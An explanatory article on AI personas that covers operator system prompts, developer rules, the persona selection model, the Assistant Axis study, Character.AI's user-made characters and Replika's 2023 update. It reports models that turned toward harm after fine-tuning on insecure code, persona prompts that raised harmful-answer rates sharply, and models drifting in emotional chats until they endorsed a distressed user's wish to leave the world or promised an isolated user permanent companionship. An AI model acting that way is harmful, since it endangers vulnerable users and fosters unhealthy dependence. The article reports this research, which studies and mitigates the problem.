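# Personas in AI products: system-prompt characters, Character.AI and companion apps

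## What "persona" means in a product and in alignment research

In commercial AI, a persona is a character that a company or a user gives to a chatbot, mostly by writing text that describes its name, manner, backstory or role. A simple example is an online shop's assistant with a first name and a cheerful tone. Character.AI lets its users write such characters, and one of the characters on its platform is at the centre of the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. The companion app Replika offers a persona as a friend or partner. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, use the word for the character, including its dispositions, that a model has by default as a result of training. The terms "product persona" and "trained persona" distinguish the two meanings.

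The distinction matters because a product persona is added to a model that already has a trained one. A shop can name its assistant with one sentence in the system prompt, but whether that assistant will lie to a customer about being human depends largely on another company's training.

### A shop assistant in four sentences

Both kinds of persona need a language model, the program that produces the chatbot's replies. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text by processing large amounts of it. At the end of this stage it has no settled character. Post-training turns it into an assistant with settled habits. The developer shows it example conversations, then adjusts it to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do both kinds of training and sell access to the resulting models. A business that builds a product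 on another company's model is called an operator.

The operator's main tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. The prompt and the conversation must together fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, when a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, the system keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest, possibly without the user knowing.

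Here is an invented system prompt for an invented shop:

> You are Tilly, the shop assistant of Garrick Lamps, an online lighting shop. Be warm and brief. Help with products, orders and returns, and politely decline anything else. Do not discuss which company's AI model we use.

When a customer asks "what is your name?", the model answers "I'm Tilly", and that answer comes entirely from the operator's text. If the shop had assigned a role without a name, the model would probably have given a name from its training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and then asked its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab.

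If a user asks, "Which model are you?", Tilly might answer, "I'm afraid I can't say which company's model we use." The operator's fourth sentence requires the refusal, but the model developer influences the form it takes. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), discusses a similar case, in which the operator wants to keep a system prompt secret. A model could protect the secret by feigning ignorance or by saying that it isn't allowed to reveal the prompt. Feigning ignorance is a lie, and the paper predicts that training a model to do it would produce a character more willing to lie elsewhere.

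If someone asks Tilly "Are you a human?", the answer should be "No, I'm an AI assistant." The shop's four sentences don't determine this answer. If the shop builds on Claude, Anthropic's model, then Anthropic's rules require it, and would still require it if the shop added a fifth sentence saying Tilly is a woman in the Leeds warehouse.

### What an operator may change

Those rules are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which mostly sets out priorities for the model to weigh and contains few flat prohibitions. It names Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties whose instructions count. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the disclosure rule, which says that Claude must never trick people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a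 non-Claude AI persona". The wording implies that an operator may give Claude another name and character. It also allows for fiction, since a user who requests a story with a human narrator and then asks the narrator whether it is an AI is presumably not asking sincerely.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which calls operators "developers", ranks instructions by five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one. Root rules come only from the document and system rules only from OpenAI, so operators write at the third level. Tilly's name, tone and scope belong there. A customer who asks Tilly for help with a school essay will get a polite refusal, because the shop's restriction outranks the customer's request. OpenAI justifies giving operators this latitude by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.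 Most style rules are guidelines, the lowest level, which even a hint can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

Operators cannot override root-level rules. Most of these rules concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law, but in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a root-level section that bears closely on personas. The section, called "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even where the user sees it as a companion. An operator may therefore write a warm and attentive character, but not one that draws users away from other people. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including one against joining in sexualised, violent or self-harm role-play. A further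 revision on August 18, 2026 clarified what kinds of relational interaction suit teenagers. OpenAI reports no change to the order of authority in either of these later revisions.

Both documents describe intentions, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. An operator's prompt works only because post-training has produced a model that follows such prompts, and a developer's rule restrains the operator only as far as the same training has instilled it. What Tilly will do therefore depends on the model's underlying character.

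### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah named a widespread account of where that character comes from. They do not claim the idea as their own, since several writers had put it forward since 2022. They start from the premise that predicting text means predicting people. If Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model continuing the story must in some way represent what each of them believes and wants. Pre-training on novels, speeches and web forums thus produces a program that can simulate a vast range of characters, human and otherwise.

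Developers can get a crude assistant from a pretrained language model through prompting alone. They write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", precede it with example conversations (Askell and colleagues used fourteen in 2021), and have the model continue the Assistant's lines. At this stage the assistant is, in effect, a product persona. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training keeps this basic arrangement. In their view, it selects one character, the Assistant, from the model's repertoire and refines its traits, which then largely govern what the product does.

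The selection works roughly like weighing evidence. Let h be a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, such as "helpful" or "malicious". After training on an answer y to a question x, the new weight of h is proportional to its old weight multiplied by P(y | x, h), the probability that such a character would give that answer. Training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, which the text in the context window narrows further. On this account, a system prompt acts on the same distribution as training does, but only for the length of a conversation. Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version, in which post-training is only this kind of update, somewhat too strong.

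Their best evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere in odd ways. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had that effect, because the answers implied something different about whoever was giving them. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

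Evidence from inside the models also supports this view. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that they called the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. It was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that talk as if they had bodies, such as the Claude model that ran a vending business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weaker evidence, because any program that learns from human prose might use human phrases without simulating anyone in particular.

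The authors are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, in which the language model is an alien agent that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the character and has no goals. One of their own results is evidence against the purest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text, written in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would lead to a harmless probability exercise if it came up heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. The authors also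 think it plausible that much larger amounts of post-training will teach models more from scratch and make the theory less useful.

One objection is that the theory fits too easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could equally have explained a model that learned to write such code and stayed benign. An example with invented numbers helps to test this objection. Suppose the model gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1 percent and a harmless one 99 percent, and that the malicious one would write a given security hole with probability 0.9 and the harmless one with probability 0.1. After a single example, the probability of the malicious Assistant rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 percent. The harmless Assistant is still far more likely, but the malicious one is about eight times as probable as before, and the theory requires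 only a rise over the original model. The bird names are harder to explain away, because few living people use them. Still, nobody fixed the probabilities in advance, and until someone does, the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that if post-training only selects and refines what a model has already learned, the base model should already contain the ingredients of the finished Assistant. It examines how much of the finished model's behaviour one can infer by questioning the base model.

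### How far a role or a conversation moves the Assistant

Lu and colleagues measured the two kinds of persona on a single scale. They used three models whose internals can be inspected (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they wrote five system prompts and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected answers the model gave as itself. As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Averaging these over a role's answers gives the role a position in a many-dimensional space.

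The roles differ mainly along one line, which is nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, analysts and consultants are towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are towards the other. The default Assistant is only 0.03 from the first end, on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default character minus the average over the roles that the model fully played. They also found that the axis does not originate in post-training. In two models that had only gone through pre-training, pushing activations along the axis shifted the text towards therapists, consultants and other helpful humans, as one would expect from the persona selection model.

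Role instructions move a model along this axis, which can make it more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers tested 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a system prompt assigning a persona likely to comply. With the persona, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Pushing the activations back towards the Assistant end lowered the rate significantly. In a separate test on ordinary roles, the further a role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and the particular role also matters a good deal. The "demon" role led to more harm than the "angel" role, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

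Conversation can have a similar effect without any role instruction. The team had three other AI models play users in coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each setting. The three models being tested stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical talks, whichever model played the user. In one conversation, Llama began cautiously with a user in distress, came to describe their bond as special, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

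The model's position on the axis appears to depend mainly on the latest user message, not on gradual change over the conversation. The content of that message predicted where the next reply would fall quite well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). In emotional conversations, users repeatedly send messages that move the model away from the Assistant, by disclosing vulnerability or demanding that the model describe its inner life. A practical question can bring it back. Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, moved back toward the Assistant after a series of requests for ordinary explanations, then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the trials.

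The researchers also tried a remedy called activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replace the activation h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the axis and τ is a floor taken from the model's normal range. This changes the activation only when its component along the axis is below the floor, in which case it raises that component to the floor. Capping cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to commercial chatbots, because the users were simulated and the three models were neither at the frontier nor running in a reasoning mode.

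### Where the two senses part

| | Product persona | Trained persona |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The operator, or a user | The company that trains the model |
| Where it lies | In text that the model reads | In the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the context window | Until the company retrains or replaces the model |
| What counts as failure | Breaking character | Having bad dispositions |

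The row on duration is a simplification. A product persona can fade even while its text remains in the prompt. Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that models keep to a system-prompt persona markedly less well within a few turns, as they give the prompt less attention. A trained persona lasts across conversations, but the drift experiments show that it can slip within a single one. It does seem to be the character a model returns to. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how improbable text written by a model in a given role is according to the same model acting as the Assistant. The text is improbable at first, but becomes less so as evidence of the role builds up.

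The two standards of failure can also conflict. If the Leeds warehouse were in Tilly's prompt, "No, I'm an AI" would break character, but it would also be the answer Anthropic's training is meant to produce. In another of the simulated conversations, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. That promise fits a companion product's role perfectly, but Lu and colleagues count it as harm.

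A model that behaves well by default may still behave badly in a role. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the character a model expresses from the prompt that elicits it, and points out that a trait can score low under the ordinary Assistant prompt but high when a system prompt asks for it. Testing only the default Assistant therefore doesn't show how the model will behave when it plays characters written by operators and users.

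## Character.AI: how users make characters, and what they make

On Character.AI, users write the characters, as the lamp shop wrote Tilly. Most are written for strangers to talk to. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two engineers who had built experimental chatbots at Google, founded the company in November 2021 and opened a public beta in September 2022. Two years later the site had more than 20 million monthly users.

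Unlike the lamp shop, which rented its model, Character.AI trained its own. According to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, the company did both pre-training and post-training until its deal with Google. In that 2024 deal, Google licensed the company's technology and hired its founders and pre-training team. Character.AI kept a post-training team, which adjusts models to the preferences users show in the product. The company therefore shapes the trained persona and runs the product, but its users write most of the product personas.

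### Writing a character

On Character.AI, a "character" is a chatbot that a user defines by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) records the form's text fields and their limits.

| Field | Limit (letters, spaces and signs) | Required | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Yes | Appears in the chat and in search |
| Tagline | 50 | No | Helps other users find the character |
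| Description | 500 | No | Gives the character's account of itself |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Yes | Opens every new chat |
| Definition | 32,000 | No | Holds backstory, instructions and sample dialogue |

An invented example is Ines Harrow, a character with the tagline "Keeps the lighthouse, distrusts visitors". Her description gives her age and her reasons for living alone. In the greeting, Ines unlocks the door, says the last ferry left an hour ago and asks the visitor how they got there. The definition adds her history, a rule that she never discusses her brother, and a few lines showing how she talks. A creator in a hurry could write only the name and the greeting.

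The creator can also choose a picture, a voice and up to five tags. New characters are public by default, but the creator can make them private, or unlisted so that only people with the link can find them. One checkbox hides the definition from other users, and another lets the model vary the greeting from chat to chat. The form is designed for one character per chatbot, but many creators put a whole family or school class into one.

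On Character.AI, a "persona" is a user's description of themselves. If a user called Noor writes that she is a marine biologist who dislikes small talk, that note is her persona, and Ines is the character. The company's guide for creators, the *character book*, lists four influences on a reply: the character's fields, the user's persona, the current conversation, and training from earlier conversations, for example through star ratings. A creator controls only the fields. In the guide's example, a character built to play a word game may still go along with a user who starts talking about something else.

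### How the text becomes a prompt

The model receives all this as one stretch of text, which the company's software reassembles for every reply. Character.AI has published a library for doing this, *Prompt Poet*. Its documentation defines a prompt as a function of a template, the data that goes into it and a limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The template is a list of named parts with gaps for details such as the character's name. It can also contain simple logic, such as an instruction to repeat one part for every message in the chat.

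Each part of the prompt can have a truncation priority, a number that sets the order in which the library drops parts when the prompt exceeds the limit, starting with the highest. Parts with no number, or with zero, always stay. In the documentation's demonstration, a 90-token prompt contains instructions, a line introducing some sample dialogue, the dialogue, and one message from a user. With a limit of 80 tokens, the library drops the introductory line. At 60, it also drops the sample dialogue. At 30, it reports an error, because the parts it can't drop total 36 tokens.

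Messages usually have the same priority, in which case the library drops the oldest first. Suppose Ines's permanent text takes 50 tokens, each message takes 20, and the limit is 120. Message 1 is her greeting. In message 2 the visitor says, "I'm Noor, and I came here by kayak." In message 6 Noor asks, "Do you remember my name?"

| Ines replies to | Full prompt in tokens | What the model receives |
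|---|---|---|
| Message 2 | 50 + 2 × 20 = 90 | Everything |
| Message 4 | 50 + 4 × 20 = 130 | Permanent text and messages 2 to 4 (110 tokens) |
| Message 6 | 50 + 6 × 20 = 170 | Permanent text and messages 4 to 6 (110 tokens) |

At message 6, the model still has the text that makes Ines a wary lighthouse keeper. Unless someone has repeated Noor's name since, the model no longer has it and can only avoid the question or guess. Real limits run to thousands of tokens, so the same forgetting happens much later.

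To save money, the library often cuts more than it has to. A company can store the computation it has done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for the next reply, but only if that beginning hasn't changed. Removing one old message every turn would change the text each time, so the stored work couldn't be reused. *Prompt Poet* therefore removes a larger block at once and then keeps the same cutting point for several turns. According to ZenML, Character.AI reused about 95 percent of its computation this way, and the engineer said that without it "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow".

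The library's templates are samples, and the company's live prompts are more complicated. They draw on the character, the type of chat, the user's persona, pinned memories and the conversation so far, according to Groeneveld in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of the company's post about the library. In his talk, the engineer described character definitions as text that the system never removes, which supports the main point of the example. Pinning partly remedies the forgetting, so Noor could pin her name. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families from the Welsh government, notes that users can choose information for a character to always remember.

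The greeting may be more likely than the definition to be dropped from a long chat. If the live site treats it as an ordinary message, as the example does, it is dropped first. For a character with only a name and a greeting, the model would then have almost nothing the creator wrote and would be continuing from its own recent replies.

Kieserman and colleagues tested from the outside which fields reach the model. They made 40 copies of one character and stated its age, 21, in only one field of each copy. Ten copies had it in the tagline, ten in the description, ten in the greeting and ten in the definition. When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused. All four fields therefore reach the model, at least at the start of a chat.

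They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages, such as 21 in one field and 61 in another, to see which field the character would follow. Some combinations seemed to favour one field over another, but not consistently. With more contradictions, the character became more likely to give an age that was in none of the fields. They found no ranking among the fields like the one OpenAI sets for instructions, so a creator who enters contradictory details can't predict the result.

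### What people make

Two studies have examined large numbers of characters. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) gathered about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 and analysed 2.1 million English greetings. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. It is unclear how much of the site that covers, because they cite a total of 18 million characters, while the engineer in the ZenML summary spoke of more than 200 million.

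Kieserman and colleagues took 2,468 English-language characters from their collection for closer reading. Of these, 1,468 were the most popular by interactions or upvotes, with a median of 28.8 million interactions. The other 1,000 were a random sample, with a median of 796 interactions.

| | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unclear whether intimate | 32% | 43% |
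| Clearly not intimate | 5% | 6% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

"Intimate" covers anything from a secret crush to a marriage. A power imbalance might mean the character is a chief executive and the user an assistant, and an unhealthy attachment is one that the text describes in words such as "possessive" or "obsessive". The violence category includes characters who hit the user, but also those the text calls ruthless or who would kill to protect the user. So not all of the characters in the 22 percent are abusive partners, but some are. One creator described a character as "abusive and doesn't love you" and left it to the user to win him over.

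All three darker qualities are 1.5 to 2 times as common among popular characters as in the random sample. The popular column is also the better guide to what users meet, because 1.6 percent of characters accounted for over 80 percent of all interactions, according to Lee and Joseph. But popularity is an imperfect measure of taste, since a character that the site puts on its front page will get more chats whatever its merits.

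Greetings tend to give the user the less powerful role. Lee and Joseph had two graduate students, who did not know the purpose of the task, read 300 greetings each. The students judged the user less powerful than the other figures in 43 percent of cases and more powerful in 17 percent. They judged the user more feminine in 33 percent and less feminine in 10 percent. This fits Kieserman and colleagues' finding that, among the popular chatbots whose text indicated a gender, 87 percent included at least one male character.

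Kieserman and colleagues' counts don't support the claim in their discussion that an overwhelming majority of characters were explicitly "underage-coded". Only 344 of the popular characters had a stated age, and about a fifth of those included someone aged 13 to 17. That is roughly 5 percent of the popular sample, and the figure for the random sample is about 4 percent. The true share is probably higher, because many characters have a school setting and no stated age. The site admitted users from the age of 13 at the time, and has since barred minors from open-ended chat.

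Much of the rest is fan fiction. A fandom, in these studies, is an existing world or group with a following, such as Harry Potter, the game *Genshin Impact* or a K-pop band. Lee and Joseph looked for names that belong to a fandom. They counted 25.5 percent of characters under a strict rule, which requires a full name or at least two names from the same fandom, and 53.8 percent when a single name was enough. The lower figure is best read as a minimum, because human readers placed half of a small sample of characters in a fandom after the method had found no such name for them. Kieserman and colleagues found 57 percent in their random sample, which is close to the looser estimate.

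Other characters offer help or a chance to try out an identity. One called "Psychologist", which opens by asking what brings the user here today, had 197 million chats and was among the ten most used in Lee and Joseph's data. Lee and Joseph also found groups of greetings in which the user comes out as transgender, has an autistic meltdown and receives comfort, or is caught harming themselves. Their sorting of greetings into themes was rough, and people checking it agreed with the assigned theme 69 percent of the time. It is therefore better evidence of which themes exist than of how common each one is.

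Most creators write very little. Only 33 percent of the characters in Lee and Joseph's collection had a description, and only 4 percent had a definition. The second figure may be too low, because creators can hide definitions from the public, but it suggests that the largest field on the form is usually empty. A famous character needs little text. Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had 333 million chats, and his greeting is a single line ordering the user to bow. Unless his creator hid a long definition, the model must have supplied most of the character from its training. This fits the argument by Marks and colleagues that a prompt picks out a character the model can already simulate.

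Both studies examined what creators wrote and not the conversations that followed, so they don't show how often characters described as violent act violently, or how often characters described as innocent behave otherwise. They also leave out private characters and nearly all characters in languages other than English. Kieserman and colleagues provide some evidence about behaviour from 2,078 Reddit posts, in which users regularly complain that characters don't match their descriptions. Some users reported flirtation in role-play between parents and children. Another said a character proposed marriage after a single compliment. More often, users complained about filters that cut off a kiss or stopped a reply halfway. People who post about a product on Reddit are not typical of its users, so the posts show that these things happen but not how often.

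### Characters of real people

The form's name field shows "Albert Einstein" as sample text, and many creators have made characters based on living people. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters based on real people, mostly K-pop singers, YouTube personalities and athletes. Kieserman and colleagues probably undercount such characters because they started from the site's own index, which left out popular imitations of people such as Elon Musk. They tried to make up for this by visiting creators' pages.

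Users have also made characters based on dead people who were never famous, the case in which consent is hardest to assume. Jennifer Ann Crecente's former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In 2024 her father told Character.AI about a chatbot based on her, and the company removed it. It also took down characters based on Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old murder victim, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. After the Russell case, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that the Online Safety Act covers content from chatbots that imitate real people.

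A character based on a real person gets its words from a different source than a fictional one like Sukuna. The model has learned a good deal about celebrities from public text but probably almost nothing about a private person, so it has to invent what she says beyond the few facts the creator types in. Hwb lists versions of real people among the risks for families, but it focuses on children who use the site. The Crecente case concerns people who have never opened the site and who learn of the character only by chance, if at all.

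### Who answers for what a character says

Kieserman and colleagues found that Reddit users disagreed about whom to blame when a character behaves badly. Some blamed creators who didn't know how to use the form, some asked the complaining user what they had done to provoke the character, and others held the platform responsible. Some creators warned in their greetings that they did not fully control what the character might say. Several users believed that characters pick up habits from other people's chats. This is partly right, since user feedback slowly influences a character's replies, according to the *character book*.

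Knowing how the prompt is put together helps to identify what caused a character's behaviour in some cases. If a creator writes that a boyfriend never lets the user leave the flat, and the character does this, the creator asked for it and the company allowed it. If a character written as a kindly father starts to flirt, and neither the creator's text nor the user's messages led there, the cause lies in the model, which the company trained. Many cases will be mixed, and outsiders can seldom settle them because the definition may be hidden and the chat is private. Only the company has access to the fields, the conversation and the model.

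Kieserman and colleagues also distinguish Character.AI from an ordinary fan fiction website, which hosts stories that people wrote. On Character.AI, the company's own model writes the replies that carry the risk, and nobody can review a reply before it exists. They suggest tags, content warnings, a way to hide intimate characters, and audits of the model's output. The argument against simply tightening the filters is that adults use the site for the kind of romance and fantasy long found in novels, and may move to less regulated services if they can't find it there.

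The text that creators enter is easier to supervise than conversations, because the company can read it before anyone starts a chat. Character.AI runs a keyword filter on that text to keep out slurs and profanity. Kieserman and colleagues nevertheless found a public character whose text described it as a "pedophile". They reported it to the company, and it was still online several months later.

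## Replika: a companion whose maker changed its behaviour

Replika gives each user a single companion for a long-term relationship, whereas Character.AI offers millions of characters that users can switch between. Luka, a San Francisco company, makes Replika and controls the model behind every companion.

Luka's main product was once a chatbot that recommended restaurants. Its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, traces Replika to the death of a friend in 2015. She turned his text messages into a chatbot, which helped her remember their conversations, and later developed the idea into an app for the public. Luka released it in November 2017. The chatbot based on her friend imitated a specific person, whereas a Replika acquires its particular character from its user.

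### What the user shapes and what the company controls

Users shape their companion partly through settings. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that subscribers can choose whether it is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and can pay to change its appearance, personality and knowledge. About half of users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

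Memory also makes a companion specific to its user. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records how Luka described its system to the Italian data protection authority in 2023. The company keeps a database that can include a user's profile, interests and past topics of conversation, and the model bases each reply on the latest messages. Users can also mark replies with labels such as "love", "meaningless" or "offensive". Luka removes names and other identifiers from these reactions and the surrounding bits of conversation. It then uses them to adjust the model, so each user's ratings slightly affect everyone's companion.

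Suppose a user, Marta, names her Replika Otto, sets him to "partner" and tells him about her night shifts. If Luka retrains the model or adds a filter, Otto may answer her differently that same evening, even though she has changed nothing. Her settings and the app's saved memories make up a product persona, but Luka controls the trained persona beneath it.

### The order and the update of 2023

On 2 February 2023, the Italian authority ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press tests that had pointed to risks for children and emotionally fragile people. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who then said they were under age. The authority also thought that Replika's promises to improve mood and calm anxiety could increase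 the risk to vulnerable people. It gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply.

Luka blocked the app in Italy. Within days it also removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for all users without warning. The order had not required this. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Kuyda said Replika was never intended for erotic conversation, but users pointed out that the company had used sexually suggestive advertising.

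On Reddit, users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users complained that their companion's whole personality was different, so the change apparently also affected people on the free plan, who had never had the feature.

On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their old companion, including the erotic role-play. New users did not get erotic role-play. The Italian authority suspended its block in June, on conditions that included age checks and a clearer privacy policy. For Italy, Luka promised a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content.

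### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues studied the update and its effects on users. They use the term "identity discontinuity" for the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research on human identity found that people see a change in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive than memory loss. This may explain why users could feel they had lost a companion that still had its old name.

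To measure how attached users were, the researchers first asked 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit to rate their relationships. These users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member on closeness, support and satisfaction. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, so Replika stood out mainly for the grief they expected to feel. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

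To examine the update, the team collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

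Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts the software had labelled as sad. They found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Some users were therefore distressed, but the posts can't show how common this was, because upset people have more reason to post. Even after the update, the mental health phrases appeared in only 0.65 percent of posts.

De Freitas and colleagues accept that these posts can't establish cause, so they also ran two experiments with users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined one randomly assigned update and rated how much they would mourn the original companion.

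| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 320 users | No change | 8 |
| | No change, old version available | 16 |
| | Companion turns cold | 51 |
| | Companion turns cold, old version available | 39 |
| Second, 302 users | No change | 14 |
| | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| | Companion can love hundreds of users at once | 40 |

Luka's offer of the old version therefore helped only partly. When nothing else had changed, the same offer made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. The second experiment indicates that an update can feel like a loss even when it makes a companion more capable.

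Because participants were randomly assigned, prior loneliness can't explain the differences between the groups. But they were predicting their feelings about an imagined event, and people often predict such feelings badly. The evidence that identity discontinuity caused the effect is also weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because participants rated discontinuity and their mourning on the same page, and the two answers may have influenced each other.

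### The Italian fine and Replika in 2026

The Italian investigation ended in a decision of 10 April 2025, which fined Luka €5 million, according to Garante privacy's press release *AI* (May 2025). The authority found that Luka had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in three ways as of 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority dropped a further charge about children's consent because it reasoned that Luka did not offer the service to children and so did not need a legal basis for processing their data.

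The authority could regulate Luka's use of data and its checks on who signed up. None of these grounds concerns the distress that followed the update, and the case did not address whether a company may change a companion that people have become attached to.

Some faults remained in April 2025. A child could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one later and keep the account. Someone who failed the age check was supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and another email address. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the privacy policy. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains its model.

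An appeal against the decision is pending, according to an undated note on the authority's website. Its outcome is hard to predict. In March 2026, the Court of Rome upheld an appeal against the authority's decision about OpenAI, according to the notice that has replaced Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The authority has also sanctioned Character.AI, as Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports.

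Replika remains in business. Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, cites the company's own figure of more than 42 million registered users. That counts everyone who ever signed up, and De Freitas and colleagues put active users at 2.5 million in 2024. *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing checked in December 2026, describes a free plan of around 100 messages and a plan at $79.99 a year with unlimited chat and "full memory". Users therefore pay for part of what makes a companion particular to them. Dmytro Klochko took over from Kuyda as chief executive in 2025. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that Kuyda's newer company, Wabi, opened an AI assistant for group chats to the public in October 2026.

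### What companion use does to people

Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion app, which makes its effects hard to measure. If users are lonelier than other people, the app may have made them lonelier, or they may have been lonely already. Something else, such as a bereavement, could also have caused both the loneliness and the app use. Randomised experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers assign participants to treatments at random.

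Experiments so far offer some evidence that companions help in the short term. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research as causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness. In one of those experiments, talking to a companion for about 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another human. This is good evidence about a single conversation, but not about the effects of talking to a companion every night for a year.

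In a longer trial, published in 2025, Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. However, they chose how much to use it, so this result, like a correlation in an ordinary survey, doesn't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the results may not carry over to an app like Replika.

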